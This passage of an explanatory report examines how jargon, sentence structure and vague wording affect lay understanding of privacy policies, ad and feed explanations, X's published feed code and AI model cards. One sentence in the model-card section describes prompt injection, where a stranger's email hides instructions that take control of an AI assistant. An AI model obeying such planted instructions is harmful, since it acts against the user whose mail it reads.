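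If a fraction p of users visited the page, the expected share of "yes" reports is 0.25 + 0.5p. When 35% of phones report "yes", the developer can work out that p is about 20%. But a "yes" from one phone is only weak evidence that its user visited the page. Out of 100 phones, the 20 that belong to visitors send about 15 true "yes" reports and the other 80 send about 20 false ones, so only 15 in 35, or 43%, of the "yes" reports are true.

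The strength of the protection depends on a number called epsilon (ε). Changing one person's data must not change the probability of any possible report by more than a factor of e^ε. In the example, the largest ratio is 0.75 / 0.25 = 3, so ε = ln 3, or about 1.1. If each phone instead reports the truth 99% of the time, the ratio is 99 and ε is about 4.6. The 20 visitors then send 19.8 true "yes" reports on average and the other 80 people send 0.8 false ones, so 96% of the "yes" reports are true. The developer could truthfully write "we use differential privacy" in both cases, but in the second it would know almost exactly who had visited the page.

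The developer could also collect everyone's exact answers and add noise only to the totals it publishes. That protects users from people who read the statistics, but not from the developer's own staff. A lay reader would learn more from a sentence about the effect, such as "Our staff can see whether you opened this page, but nobody can tell for sure from the figures we publish."

Explaining a practice changes how people feel about it. Tang and colleagues asked people to rate their comfort, from 1 to 5, with policies that used a technical term and with others that described the same practice in plain words. Average comfort with collecting "metadata" fell from 2.71 to 2.36 when the policy listed the types of data involved, while comfort with "encryption" rose from 2.84 to 3.45 when the policy explained the protection.

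In a follow-up with 108 people, an explanation also made participants more willing to accept a policy that used anonymised information. They rated imaginary policies, so the results can't show how people would behave, but the results do suggest that jargon hides protections as well as intrusions. A firm that protects data well may therefore gain from explaining what it does.

### Words or sentences?

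Most of these studies test terms one at a time or in short passages, so they can't show whether vocabulary is the main obstacle in a long document. Martínez, Mollica and Gibson (2022), in *Poor writing, not specialized concepts, drives processing difficulty in legal language*, argued that it isn't the main obstacle in contracts. They thought much of the difficulty came from the way lawyers build sentences. Some legal theorists hold instead that the law is hard to read because it depends on expert concepts, in which case plainer wording would lose some of the meaning.

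They first analysed a corpus of about 10 million words, comparing contracts with nine other kinds of English, including newspapers, film scripts and academic papers. Contracts contained far more rare words, passive verbs, unusual capitals and clauses nested inside other clauses. The researchers then ran two experiments with 184 people, comparing passages that had these features with versions that had the same meaning without them. People, including experienced readers, remembered and understood less of the legalistic passages. Nested clauses reduced recall more than any other feature.

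Rare words also made the text harder. According to MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences, the department where Gibson works, people did better when "tenant" and "landlord" replaced "lessee" and "lessor". Passive verbs and capital letters made no difference.

Nested clauses are hard to read because they strain working memory. In "The data that the app that your school requires collects goes to advertisers," the reader has to remember "data" and "app" until reaching the verbs "collects" and "goes", and then match each verb to the right noun. "Your school requires an app. The app collects data, which goes to advertisers" has the same meaning and vocabulary without that strain.

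Privacy policies probably have the same problem, because the same kind of lawyers write them. But the result can't explain why people misread privacy labels, which contain hardly any sentences. Simpler syntax also wouldn't help readers understand "sale", because someone could remember perfectly that a company "does not sell" data and still draw the wrong conclusion.

Technological terms also have fewer everyday synonyms than legal ones. "Lessee" can become "tenant", but "pixel tag" has no such equivalent, so a writer has to explain it. Sentence structure may well be the bigger obstacle in a long policy, while vocabulary is the bigger one in a label or wherever a familiar word has a special meaning.

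Explaining every technical term where it appears could make sentences harder for lay readers to follow. Lawyers often define a term in the middle of a sentence, which puts the definition in a nested clause.

### One sentence, rewritten

This invented sentence has both faults:

> The affiliates to which we disclose the usage data that pixel tags on partner sites transmit may conduct interest-based advertising.

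Changing only the terms gives:

> Tiny invisible images on other websites send us a record of your browsing. We give this record to our sister companies, which may show you adverts based on it.

Every word is now familiar, but the sentence is still hard to follow. The plain descriptions are longer than the terms they replaced, so 18 words now separate the subject, "companies", from its verb, "may show", compared with 14 between "affiliates" and "may conduct" in the original. The Flesch-Kincaid grade falls only slightly, from 13.5 to 13.0.

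Changing the syntax as well gives:

> Some other websites contain tiny invisible images that let us see which pages you open. We give this record to our sister companies. They may use it to choose adverts for you.

The grade falls to 6.3, and each subject is now next to its verb. The order also helps, because readers learn how the company gets the data before they learn where it goes.

Changing only the syntax would have produced "Pixel tags on partner sites transmit usage data. We disclose this data to affiliates. The affiliates may conduct interest-based advertising." This version scores 10.6, clearly better than the original. But only 29% of the people Tang and colleagues surveyed could define "pixel tag", so most readers would still not know how the company got their data.

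A lawyer might object that "affiliates" has a defined legal meaning and "sister companies" doesn't. The firm could keep the legal definition in a separate sentence or list the companies by name. Listing them would tell users more than either term.

Neither change deals with "may", so users still don't know whether the sister companies actually choose adverts this way.

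## How does specialised wording disempower people?

Specialised wording can weaken readers' position even when it does not cause a specific misunderstanding. It can put them off, satisfy them too easily, or help convince them that reading is pointless. Their click on "I agree" counts whether or not they understood the text. Most experiments on this come from research into how scientists explain their work to the public, so applying their findings to firms' disclosures takes some inference.

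### Feeling unqualified

In *Jargon as a barrier to effective science communication* (2019), Bullock, Colón Amill and colleagues asked 650 American adults to read three short paragraphs, on self-driving cars, surgical robots and 3D bioprinting. One version of each paragraph had ten technical terms, and the other replaced them with everyday words. For example, the technical version described a surgical robot that used AI for "motion scaling and tremor reduction", while the plain version described programming that made the robot's movements "more precise and less shaky".

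On a seven-point scale, people rated the text 4.57 for ease of reading with jargon and 5.27 without it. Those who found the text harder argued with it more, saw more risk in the technologies and supported them less. The researchers measured all of this in one sitting, so they could not be sure that the difficulty caused the resistance.

The same 650 people also answered questions about themselves. Those who had read the jargon said they were less interested in science, less informed about it and less qualified to discuss it, according to Ohio State University's *The use of jargon kills people's interest in science, politics* (2020). Shulman, Dixon and colleagues' *The Effects of Jargon on Processing Fluency, Self-Perceptions, and Scientific Engagement* (2020) attributes this to jargon making people identify less with the scientific community. Because the participants were the same, the two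 papers amount to one experiment.

Half of the people who read the technical version could move the mouse over a term to see a definition, in the same words as the plain version, but they found the text just as hard as the other half did. Shulman thinks the difficult words have already told readers that "they don't belong" by the time the definition appears. But some readers may never have opened a definition, and Bullock and colleagues did not measure comprehension. The result is therefore good evidence against putting explanations behind a link or a symbol, but weaker evidence against explaining a term in the main text.

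Jargon seems to matter less when people badly want the information. In March and April 2020, Shulman and Bullock gave 393 people a text about COVID-19, flood risk or federal emergency policy, with or without 20 technical terms (*Don't dumb it down*, 2020). Jargon lowered the ease rating by 0.74 points for emergency policy and 0.47 for flooding, but made no significant difference for COVID-19. Most privacy notices are probably like the emergency policy text, since few people open one with an urgent question. A data breach notice might be closer to the COVID-19 text.

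The type of jargon matters too. In a 2024 experiment, 209 people read a news story about a lung cancer drug, with or without terms for scientific methods, such as "random assignment" and "causality". The terms did not make the story significantly harder to read overall, although liberals, unlike conservatives, found it harder. The sample was small, and many people meet these terms at school. If familiar terms don't put readers off, words like "sale" and "sensitive" probably won't make anyone feel unqualified, but they mislead people who feel able to read them.

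Writers seem to lose little by avoiding jargon. In a survey of 1,192 people, *Jargon avoidance in the public communication of science* found that less jargon made the author seem more honest and better-intentioned. The survey did not reproduce the drawbacks of plain wording that earlier researchers had reported.

### Satisfying but empty explanations

Jargon can also make a bad explanation seem better. Cruz and Lombrozo (2025), in *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon*, ran nine online experiments with 6,698 people. They began with circular explanations, which only restate what they are supposed to explain. For example, one explanation of why some candy gives off sparks when crushed was, "Because candy is crushed, this can result in visible light."

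The researchers then put jargon into the text in two ways. In one version, they added phrases about colliding "charged leptons" and "electromagnetic waves" to the original sentence. In the other, they replaced plain words with jargon, keeping the length about the same. In further experiments, they did the same with partial explanations and with complete ones, which described each step from cause to effect. Participants rated how satisfying and how comprehensible each text was on seven-point scales. The table shows how the jargon changed the ratings compared with the plain version.

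| Rating | Explanation | Jargon added | Jargon replacing plain words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfying | Circular | +0.68 | +0.40 |
| Satisfying | Partial | No significant change | −0.31 |
| Satisfying | Complete | No significant change | −0.39 |
| Comprehensible | Circular | No significant change | −0.48 |
| Comprehensible | Partial | −0.60 | −0.94 |
| Comprehensible | Complete | −0.55 | −0.83 |

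Jargon made only the circular explanations more satisfying, and it never made a text easier to understand. This helps to reconcile the results with those of Bullock and colleagues, who used paragraphs with some content and asked how easy they were to read.

Cruz and Lombrozo think readers notice the gap in a circular explanation and assume that the jargon fills it. To test this, they asked people to what extent each explanation had gaps. Adding jargon made circular explanations seem to have fewer gaps, and this accounted for much of the rise in satisfaction. The effect held when the researchers invented the jargon, for instance by changing "hydrolysis" to "dryholysis", so people could not have been learning from the terms. It also held when the explanations appeared as social media posts.

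Jargon made writers look like experts whether their explanations were complete or circular, but it made only the circular ones more satisfying. The appearance of expertise alone therefore doesn't seem to explain why jargon made those explanations more satisfying.

The researchers then tried two ways of correcting the illusion. In one experiment, people had to answer a follow-up question that the circular explanation couldn't help them answer. In another, they had to write their own explanation. Both reduced the advantage of jargon from roughly one point to half a point, but neither removed it. Trying to explain also made people less confident. At first, those who had read jargon were more confident that they could explain the phenomenon than those who had read the plain text. But only 22% of the good-quality explanations written after reading jargon contained any jargon.

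A firm's notice could have the same effect. Suppose a firm writes:

> We keep your location history after you close your account because we retain certain data.

This is circular. The firm could add jargon:

> We keep your location history after you close your account because we retain certain data (specifically, to preserve referential integrity).

Referential integrity means that records in a database don't point to records that no longer exist. It is a real concern, but a firm could usually preserve it by keeping an empty record and deleting the locations. The longer sentence therefore explains no more than the first, although a lay reader might well find it more satisfying. A real explanation would be "We keep your location history for two years after you close your account, to measure whether our adverts brought people into shops."

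This is an inference, because Cruz and Lombrozo tested scientific explanations, not corporate notices. They also expect jargon to work less well on sceptical readers, and people are sceptical of firms. Only 14% of American adults think companies can be trusted to use their data with their best interests in mind, according to Turow, Lelkes and colleagues' *Americans Cannot Consent to Companies' Use of Their Data* (2023). But in the telehealth study, reading a privacy label raised people's confidence much more than their accuracy, which suggests that distrust doesn't always protect them. Readers can protect themselves by looking for the answer to a specific question, such as "When will the firm delete my data?"

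People can have good reason to be satisfied with jargon. Cruz and Lombrozo point out that a lay reader may treat an unfamiliar term as a sign that somebody else understands the matter, and in several of their experiments jargon made people more inclined to consult an expert. Consulting an expert is sensible for a question about cancer, since doctors are available to ask, but a person reading a privacy policy can usually ask only the firm.

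### Giving up

Someone who expects not to understand a notice has little reason to open it. Draper and Turow (2019) describe a wider version of this in *The corporate cultivation of digital resignation*. They define digital resignation as the condition of people who want to control the information companies have about them but feel unable to. They consider it a rational response to corporate surveillance and argue that companies' routine practices encourage it.

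In a 2022 survey of 2,014 American adults, designed to be nationally representative, Turow and colleagues counted people as resigned if they agreed with two statements, which were placed among others in random order. The first was that they wanted control over what marketers could learn about them online, and 91% agreed. The second was that they had come to believe they had little control, and 79% agreed. The share agreeing with both was 74%, up from 58% in 2015, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *Americans Don't Understand What Companies Can Do With Their Personal Data*.

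The survey also asked 17 true-or-false questions about online data practices and the law, and 77% of people failed by getting nine or fewer right. About 77% of those who passed were resigned (17% of the population passed and were resigned, while 5% passed and were not), compared with about 74% of those who failed. Knowing more about how companies use data doesn't seem to make people feel more in control, and a plainer notice alone probably wouldn't either.

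In *Why people don't demand data privacy* (2025), published in *The Conversation*, an outlet for academics writing for the public, Rohan Grover and Josh Widera suggest that people may come to feel helpless because privacy controls are confusing and inconvenient. They call the result "data disaffection", a deliberate numbness that they distinguish from not caring. They cite a 2023 Pew Research Center survey in which 81% of American adults were concerned about how companies used their data, but 61% doubted that anything they did would make much difference.

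These surveys don't show how much jargon contributes to disempowerment. In Turow and colleagues' survey, 60% of people said they did not understand how digital marketers learned about them, but 73% said they lacked the time to keep up with ways of controlling their data. Shorter documents and fewer decisions might help people who lack time more than simpler words would.

It is also unclear how much resignation changes what people do. Turow and colleagues asked people whether they would give a supermarket personal information in return for discounts, and 47% said yes. Of those, 81% were resigned, which the researchers take as a sign that resignation explains why people hand over data. But about 68% of the others were resigned too, so the difference is fairly small. People who have given up on protecting themselves may still want political action, since 79% thought it urgent for Congress to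 regulate how companies use personal information.

### Consent as a transfer of responsibility

Suppose a navigation app's terms say that the firm "may share information with partners", and a user clicks "I agree". The firm later sells a record of the user's visits to a clinic. If the user complains, the firm can point to the click, and the user has to argue that it shouldn't count as consent. Without the click, the firm would have to justify the sale.

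Privacy law in the United States relies heavily on disclosure and consent. This approach grew out of principles in a 1973 government report, including notice and choice, which were meant to give people power over organisations that kept records on them. Turow and colleagues explain that American firms can now usually treat consent as implied if their privacy policy discloses a practice and the person doesn't opt out. They cite the legal scholar Daniel Solove's argument that technology companies "take refuge" in consent. Grover and Widera similarly complain that state privacy laws mostly leave individuals to protect themselves, when the laws could bar companies from collecting certain kinds of information.

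Vague wording gives companies broader permission, because accepting "may share information with partners" allows more than accepting "will share your email address with our delivery company". *Analysis of Terms of Service on Social Media Platforms* counted vague terms in the terms of service of 13 platforms. They made up between 2.9% of the words (Pinterest) and 7.2% (LinkedIn). These percentages overstate the problem, because the list of vague terms included "personal information" and "third parties", which a platform can hardly avoid. Still, users who accept sharing with "third parties" are agreeing to share data with companies the document doesn't name.

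European law is stricter. The GDPR requires consent to be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, so clicking to accept a text that nobody could understand may not count as valid consent. But users still have to find out that their consent may be invalid and then complain, usually after the firm has used their data. Firms can also rely on legal grounds other than consent.

Turow and colleagues argue that consent is beyond repair. They say valid consent requires a person to understand what companies do and to believe that they can refuse, and by their measures only 5% of Americans meet both conditions. That figure is probably too low, because their quiz included questions that have little to do with accepting a particular service, such as whether travel sites must list the lowest air fare and whether some American cities have banned the police from using facial recognition. Someone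 could fail the quiz and still understand that an app will sell their location.

Marketers instead say that people claim to value privacy but willingly exchange data for discounts and personalised services. Most people in the survey rejected the idea, but some of the questions were leading. For example, 88% disagreed that a discount made it fair for companies to collect information "without my knowing it". When asked the fairer question of whether a store may use what it knows about customers to improve its services for them, 61% still said no.

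Other researchers think consent can still work if people are taught more about data or given better labels. The survey found that resignation is just as common among better-informed people, which counts against relying on education alone. This finding doesn't rule out consent where a firm asks one clear question and people can refuse without losing anything.

### Do firms obscure on purpose?

Firms have reasons to keep their disclosures hard to read. Long-winded wording made people accept more bad policies in the red-flag experiment, and vague wording lets a firm change its practices without changing its text. *Analysis of Terms of Service on Social Media Platforms* cites research concluding that many firms use vague language deliberately, to keep their options open and limit their legal liability. These incentives don't prove that firms are unclear on purpose, but Draper said in an interview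 published by the University of Sydney that a privacy landscape almost nobody can navigate has the same consequences "whether or not these are deliberate efforts".

Lawyers don't seem to prefer difficult text. Martínez, Mollica and Gibson had found that nested clauses were a main obstacle for readers of contracts. In 2023 they gave 105 American lawyers extracts in legal and plain English. The lawyers remembered about 45% of the legal versions and more than 50% of the plain ones, according to MIT News' *Even lawyers don't like legalese*. Non-lawyers had remembered about 38% of the legal versions. A second group of more than 100 lawyers rated the plain versions as better written, just as enforceable and more likely to win a client's agreement.

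These results count against several explanations for why legal writing is difficult. If lawyers found it too easy to notice the problem, they should have remembered both versions equally well. If they wrote it to impress one another, they should have rated it more highly. The researchers thought the most likely remaining explanation was that lawyers copy old documents and insert new conditions in the middle of existing sentences.

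In *Even Laypeople Use Legalese* (2024), Martínez, Mollica and Gibson tested part of that explanation on people with no legal training. They had 200 people write laws against crimes such as arson, or stories about someone committing them. In half of the tasks, participants wrote a simple draft and then added details. Nested clauses appeared in 48% of the sentences in the laws and 6% of those in the stories, but editing a draft did not produce significantly more of them than starting with all the details. In a second experiment, 80 people wrote either a law or a tour guide's description of the same law, and nested clauses appeared in 55% of the sentences in the laws and 26% of those in the descriptions.

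The researchers suggest that people who write laws may put in nested clauses to give them authority, much as people who write magic spells put in rhymes to make them sound like spells. Ken Adams, a specialist in drafting contracts, disputes this in Adams Drafting's *Another Misleading Attempt to Explain Why Legalese Is the Way It Is*. He thinks the participants were probably imitating the bloated legal prose they had seen all their lives. He also argues that the attitudes of individual lawyers may hardly matter, because organisations resist changing documents built up over decades.

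The imitation theory seems at least as plausible as the spell theory, and under either one, writers can confuse readers without meaning to. The editing experiment doesn't show that copying is harmless, because participants edited their own short drafts, whereas a lawyer who copies an old contract keeps the nested clauses already in it.

All of this evidence concerns how people build sentences, so it has little bearing on vague wording. OpenAI removed "may" from its European policy and later restored it, which looks more like a decision than a habit, whatever the reason. Habit can explain how a policy became hard to read, but it is a weaker excuse when a large firm knows about the problem and leaves the text unchanged.

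If firms use specialised wording mainly out of habit, they could adopt plain templates, and the lawyers' ratings suggest that their legal departments would not object much. If firms benefit from the confusion, templates won't be enough. Regulators would have to make firms test their disclosures on readers, as Britain already does with financial firms, and limit what clicking "agree" allows a firm to do.

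## Do disclosures about feeds and AI models inform ordinary users?

Notices that explain why a user is seeing a post or advert avoid most of what makes privacy policies hard to read. They consist of a few short phrases, and users can open one when they want to know. But platforms often put too little in them to answer the question, and some of the answers are wrong. Source code and model cards contain far more detail, but most of it means little to people who don't build software.

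### Why am I seeing this advert?

Facebook and Instagram have a "Why am I seeing this ad?" notice that can mention the user's age, location, an interest or an earlier visit to the advertiser's page. YouTube and X have similar notices. In the EU, Article 26 of the Digital Services Act requires online platforms to give users "meaningful information" about the main factors that determine who sees an advert.

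An advertiser sets conditions for who can see an advert, and the platform's software then chooses, from the users who qualify, those it rates as most likely to respond. Suppose a theatre in Munich asks for adults in Germany, 20 million users qualify, and the platform shows the advert to 100,000 of them. A notice listing "over 18" and "lives in Germany" is accurate, but it also applies to the 19.9 million people who never saw the advert. The user probably wanted to know why they were among the 1 in 200 who did, which depends on the platform's predictions.

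*A Year Under the DSA* (Benzaamia, El fraihi and colleagues, 2026) compared the notices on four platforms with the legal standard. The researchers took 3,500 notices from each platform, dating from September 2024 to March 2025, which a browser extension had collected from volunteers in Germany. They checked whether each explanation gave specific values, such as "aged 18–24", or only a category, such as "your age", and whether it identified where the data came from.

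| Platform | Gave specific values | Identified the source of the data |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 99.6% | 72% |
| Facebook | 98.6% | 84% of the half that the researchers could classify |
| X | 76.8% | About 15% |
| YouTube | About 1% | About 15% |

YouTube's notices mostly contained phrases such as "Your activity". Instagram did best overall, but its 99.6% for specificity is flattering, because "over 18 and living in Germany" counts as specific. About two-thirds of Instagram's explanations concerned demographic details or time and place, which rarely single anyone out. On X, 89% of explanations cited what the advertiser wanted, and none mentioned X's own part in the choice.

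The wording is occasionally unclear too. Some notices tell users they were on a "hashed list", which means that the advertiser used a standard formula to turn its customers' email addresses or phone numbers into codes, and the platform applied the same formula to its users' details to find matches. "This shop gave us a coded list of its customers, and you were on it" would be clearer and not much longer.

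Researchers find it hard to test whether the notices are accurate, because only the platform knows the real reasons. Benzaamia and colleagues partly got round this on YouTube by using adverts that appear in response to searches. They set up four new profiles: one logged out, one with personalised adverts off, one with personalised adverts on but search history off, and one with both on. Across 60 searches, such as "Rent a car", 11 adverts appeared for all four profiles.

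YouTube gave "Search Terms" as a reason only to the profile with both settings on. For the same adverts, it gave the other profiles only "time of day and general location". The researchers inferred that YouTube had used the search terms every time but disclosed this selectively. Eleven adverts is a small sample, but time of day is an unlikely reason to show a car-hire advert to someone who has just searched for car hire. Users who had limited the use of their data were therefore told less about how it was used.

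The researchers also found mismatches between notices on X and the platform's public library of adverts. For example, a user might read that an advertiser wanted people interested in "data centers", while the library listed "laptop computers" and "desktop" for the same advert. At least one must be incomplete or wrong, and the user cannot tell which.

### When AI chooses the audience

Facebook's ad notices have become vaguer in some ways as software has taken over more of the targeting. Benzaamia and colleagues traced them from 2017 to 2025. Early notices listed the advertiser's criteria, often with exact values, and later ones could include details such as a person's employer or education. A 2023 redesign improved the notices by separating the advertiser's choices from Meta's own inferences, but it also dropped some exact details and summarised people's activity as broad topics, such as "You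 have interacted with ads about travel."

Castleman and Korolova (2024), in *Why am I Still Seeing This*, suggest that Meta's notices explaining why someone sees an advert can contain little because they were designed to list the advertiser's targeting criteria. Meta's newer tools let advertisers leave out detailed criteria and have AI find the audience, using past purchases, browsing and the behaviour of similar people, so there may be little to list. The researchers found that most notices on adverts for local businesses and events contained no local targeting criteria, even though location was presumably why people saw the adverts.

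Cai, Shenoy and Gupta, Meta engineers who worked on a system for explaining adverts, said that the models use extremely complex inputs and make connections between people's activity and adverts that nobody would find intuitive. The system also had to produce an explanation within one or two seconds, while the person was looking at the advert. For many adverts, a short explanation that is both complete and easy to understand may not exist. Meta could still be plain about that, for instance by writing "The advertiser didn't choose you. Our software predicted that you might click, based on hundreds of things you have done." This would correct the common impression that somebody picked the user out.

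Castleman and Korolova also tested whether people could act on what they learned. Facebook lets users choose "See less" for a topic and promises on its help page that "you won't get as many ads about that topic", though some may still appear. The researchers recruited 201 Facebook users and had them share the adverts they saw in three rounds, about a week apart. They studied parenting and body weight control because adverts on these subjects can distress people who have lost a pregnancy or had an eating disorder. In the second round, they asked a random half of the users to choose "See less" for one of the topics, and 74 did.

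The number of adverts on the topic did not fall significantly, and the control worked less well for some people whose age and sex matched the topic's typical audience. The notices did not explain why the adverts kept coming. With only 74 people using the control, the study could have missed a modest effect. The researchers had also asked participants who saw no adverts on their topic to visit related companies' websites, which is a strong sign of interest. They argue that the control should work anyway, which seems fair for someone trying to avoid a painful subject. A woman who has had a miscarriage, for example, may well have visited dozens of baby websites before asking Facebook to stop showing her baby adverts.

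### Why am I seeing this post?

Platforms explain their feeds less openly than their adverts. Guo and Wei (2026), in *Behind the Feed*, recorded 210 places in the mobile apps of Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube, X and LinkedIn where users could find an explanation of an automated decision or do something about it. The table shows how the explanations differed by type of decision.

| Decision | Examples found | Visible beside the item | Linked to a record users could check | Offered a way to challenge the decision |
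|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering or recommending posts | 114 | 9% | 7% | 2% |
| Showing adverts | 67 | 36% | 25% | 0% |
| Moderating content | 29 | 14% | 14% | 31% |

Users typically needed two taps to reach an explanation in a menu, four to reach one in the settings and five to reach a help page. Over half of the examples (55%) gave users no way to act on them directly. Only 9% described what an action would change or for how long, so someone who taps "See less" usually can't tell whether it affects one post, one account or the whole feed.

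These percentages give every example equal weight, so a label that people see many times a day counts the same as a help page that almost nobody opens. Platforms also change their apps constantly and show different versions to different people, so Guo and Wei treat the figures as a snapshot. They did not ask any users whether the explanations made sense.

TikTok tried to explain its feed directly with a "Why this video" notice, which users found behind a question mark in the Share menu. According to Popular Science's *TikTok to tell users the 'why' behind 'For You'*, the reasons included that the video resembled others the user had interacted with or searched for, or that it came from an account they followed. Social Media Today pointed out that the notice introduced these reasons with "may include", which gave TikTok considerable leeway.

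Mousavi, Gummadi and Zannettou (2024), in *Auditing Algorithmic Explanations of Social Media Feeds*, found that an account that had never commented on anything received the explanation "You commented on similar videos" for 34% of its recommended videos. This explanation is false however loosely one reads "similar". It is also plainly written and would do very well on a comprehension test, yet lay readers could come away with a wrong idea of how their behaviour shaped the feed, unless they remembered that they never comment.

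Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026) reported in *Beyond the Checkbox* that explanatory features they had documented on TikTok in an earlier study had since disappeared.

People do seem to want explanations of this kind. Haque, Islam and Mikalef (2025), in *To Explain Or Not To Explain*, interviewed 30 people who spent at least two hours a day on Facebook. They mostly wanted an explanation when something unfamiliar appeared, and they wanted it short, non-technical and under their control. Most had never come across one. The interviewers had to stop using the word "explainability" because people in the trial interviews didn't know it. The interviews seem to date from around 2022. Participants were imagining how explanations would affect them, so the study is better evidence that people want explanations than that explanations help them.

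Users could also test their guesses instead of relying on the platform's account. *Why am I seeing this* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that creates fictional people who differ mainly in one respect, such as age or income, and shows which adverts websites give each of them. Fifteen people tried it and found patterns linking personal traits to the adverts. The tool could show a user that, say, poorer people see more adverts for discounts. It can show how the adverts would have differed for someone else, which the platforms' notices leave out, but not why a particular user saw a particular advert.

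### What the auditors checked

The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to undergo an independent audit every year and to let users choose a feed that is not based on profiling, the automated analysis of their personal data. Solarova and colleagues read four public reports from the first round of audits, published in late 2024, to see how auditors had checked these options.

The accountancy firm EY compared YouTube's recommendations before and after changing the settings and concluded that the settings had an influence, but did not say by how much. For Facebook and Instagram, EY checked that the option existed and was easy to reach, and its two reports were nearly identical. KPMG, which audited TikTok, could not get enough evidence to determine whether the settings had worked properly throughout the period.

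Solarova and colleagues complain that these checks overlooked how users experience the controls, including whether they understand them and notice any difference. A setting can pass because it exists, even if most people misunderstand what it does. The researchers also noticed that TikTok received negative conclusions where its auditors admitted the limits of their evidence, while YouTube received positive ones on claims without supporting statistics. If that pattern continues, auditors will have little reason to be candid about weak evidence.

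The researchers saw only the public versions of the reports, and the confidential parts may describe more thorough tests. Later audits may also be better. But the law is part of the problem, because it never defines the "plain and intelligible language" it requires, so each platform and auditor can choose its own standard.

An auditor could test this without access to the platform's code. It could show several hundred users the settings page and ask what choosing the feed without profiling would change, then let them use both feeds for a week and ask whether they could tell the difference.

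### X's feed code

In January 2026, X published new code for its default "For You" feed, which mixes posts from accounts a user follows with posts from others. Elon Musk presented the release as a victory for transparency, but it left out several of the parts that determine what people see. Still, according to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026), no other major social network has published parts of its recommendation code.

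The version of its feed algorithm that X released in 2023 counted a post's likes, reposts and replies, multiplied each count by a weight, and added the results. A reply was worth 27 reposts, and a reply that the original author answered was worth 75 reposts. In the 2026 version, a model similar to Grok, X's chatbot, estimates how likely each user is to like, share or reply to a post, and X combines these estimates into a score. X withheld the new weights, "for security reasons", along with the training data and the trained model.

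The weights matter a great deal. Suppose the model estimates that a user has a 10% chance of reposting post A and a 1% chance of replying to it. For post B, the chances are 4% and 3%. If a repost counts as 1 and a reply counts as w, the scores are:

A = 0.10 + 0.01w

B = 0.04 + 0.03w

Posts A and B score the same when a reply counts as much as three reposts. If replies and reposts count equally, A ranks first, with 0.11 to B's 0.07. At the 2023 weight, which counted a reply as 27 reposts, B ranks first, with 0.85 to A's 0.37. Someone with the code but not the weights could work out the three-repost threshold, but not which post the user would see first.

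Lay users can learn very little directly from the code, and what they hear about it second-hand may be wrong. Within days of the release, X users were posting long threads on how to exploit the new algorithm. In a thread with more than 350,000 views, one user wrote that X "will reward people who conversate". John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told Engadget that nobody could draw such conclusions from the release. One useful fact in the code is that the feed filters out posts more than a day old. Users would easily understand this, and X could have put it in the app.

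A programmer can learn how the system fits together, including what it filters out and which reactions it predicts, but can't run it. Ruggero Lazzaroni, who simulates social media platforms at the University of Graz, said, "we don't have the model that you need to run the algorithm".

The 2026 release is less useful than its predecessor to an auditor checking whether the feed favours certain people or opinions. In *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, from the German media research institute Leibniz-HBI, Gregor Wiedemann says that earlier versions revealed preferences for Musk's posts. Any such preference could now sit in the trained model, which has learned what gets reactions from people, and leave no trace in the code. Wiedemann believes that learning from reactions favours right-wing populists, because anger and insults attract replies, but the published code can neither confirm nor refute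 that. An auditor would need the trained model, or would have to set up test accounts and record what they are shown, which was possible before X published anything.

X's security argument has some merit, because spammers who knew that a reply counted for 27 reposts would buy replies. But X published that figure in 2023, and it could give the current weights to regulators in confidence. The problem Thickstun describes would be harder to fix, because more of the decisions are moving into neural networks that even X's engineers don't fully understand. X could publish its weights and might still have no simple explanation for why the model expects a certain user to reply to a certain post.

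### Model cards and system cards

AI developers' documents are more obviously technical. Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues (2025) say in *Blueprints of Trust*, a paper from the software company Red Hat, that model cards are most relevant to machine-learning and data-science readers. They explain how each part of a system card, from intended uses to known biases, helps organisations that are deciding whether to adopt a system, but say little about the people who use it.

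Some of the content would still interest an ordinary user. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.1 covered the risk of "prompt injection", in which somebody hides instructions in a text that the model will read. This matters to anyone who lets an AI assistant read their email, because a stranger's message might take control of it. But they would have to know the term to recognise that the section was relevant to them.

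Cards for less famous models are often very short. Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, analysed 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, as of October 2022. The average card had 191 words. Some 74% had a section on training, but only 17% had one on limitations and 15% had one on evaluation. Even among the 100 most downloaded models, only 39% had a limitations section. Habits may have changed since then, but these developers were clearly writing for people who might build on their models, and many left out the limitations, which would matter most to everyone else.

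Readability scores don't measure whether readers have the background knowledge to understand a disclosure. One developer warned that a model built on BERT, an older language model, "may have the same biases embedded within the original BERT model". The full sentence has a Flesch-Kincaid grade of about 11.8, nearly four grades below that of the typical chatbot privacy policy in 2025, but it is useless to readers who don't know what BERT is or what biases it has.

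Crisan, Drouhard and colleagues (2022), in *Interactive Model Cards*, interviewed people as they tried to use a model card. They began with ten experts in machine learning, language technology and AI ethics, all of whom doubted that a non-specialist would understand the card or know how to act on it. They then recruited 20 analysts who used machine learning models at work but had no formal training in machine learning, statistics or computer science. The card described a model that classifies sentences, such as those in film reviews, as positive or negative.

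After exploring the standard card, almost half of the analysts could not correctly explain what the model did. Four thought it was a general tool for sorting text, one confused it with its training data, and another gave no answer. Three of those who got it right were unsure. The confusion arose partly because the model was adapted from another model, so the information was spread over two cards. One analyst said they would lose patience after 30 to 40 seconds, enough time to read about 120 to 160 words.

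The general public would probably do worse. Half of these analysts used programming tools daily or weekly, and one had the job title "Machine Learning Researcher". The researchers had turned away 89 applicants for never using such models, and most people who use AI products would fall into that group.

The experts also singled out "accuracy", "precision" and "recall" as confusing terms, and one said that their own students needed a cheat sheet. A writer can't simply delete these terms, because each measures something different. Suppose a model checks 1,000 comments, of which 50 are abusive. It flags 60 comments, and 40 of those are abusive, so it has wrongly flagged 20 and missed 10.

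- Accuracy is the share of all comments it handled correctly: 970 / 1,000 = 97%.
- Precision is the share of flagged comments that were abusive: 40 / 60 = 67%.
- Recall is the share of abusive comments that it flagged: 40 / 50 = 80%.

Of the terms accuracy, precision and recall, "accuracy" is the most familiar and the most misleading. If 5% of comments are abusive, a model that flagged nothing would be 95% accurate. The standard card in the interviews gave only accuracy. A lay reader would learn more from "One in three of the comments it flags is harmless, and it misses one abusive comment in five", which gives the same information as precision and recall without using those terms.

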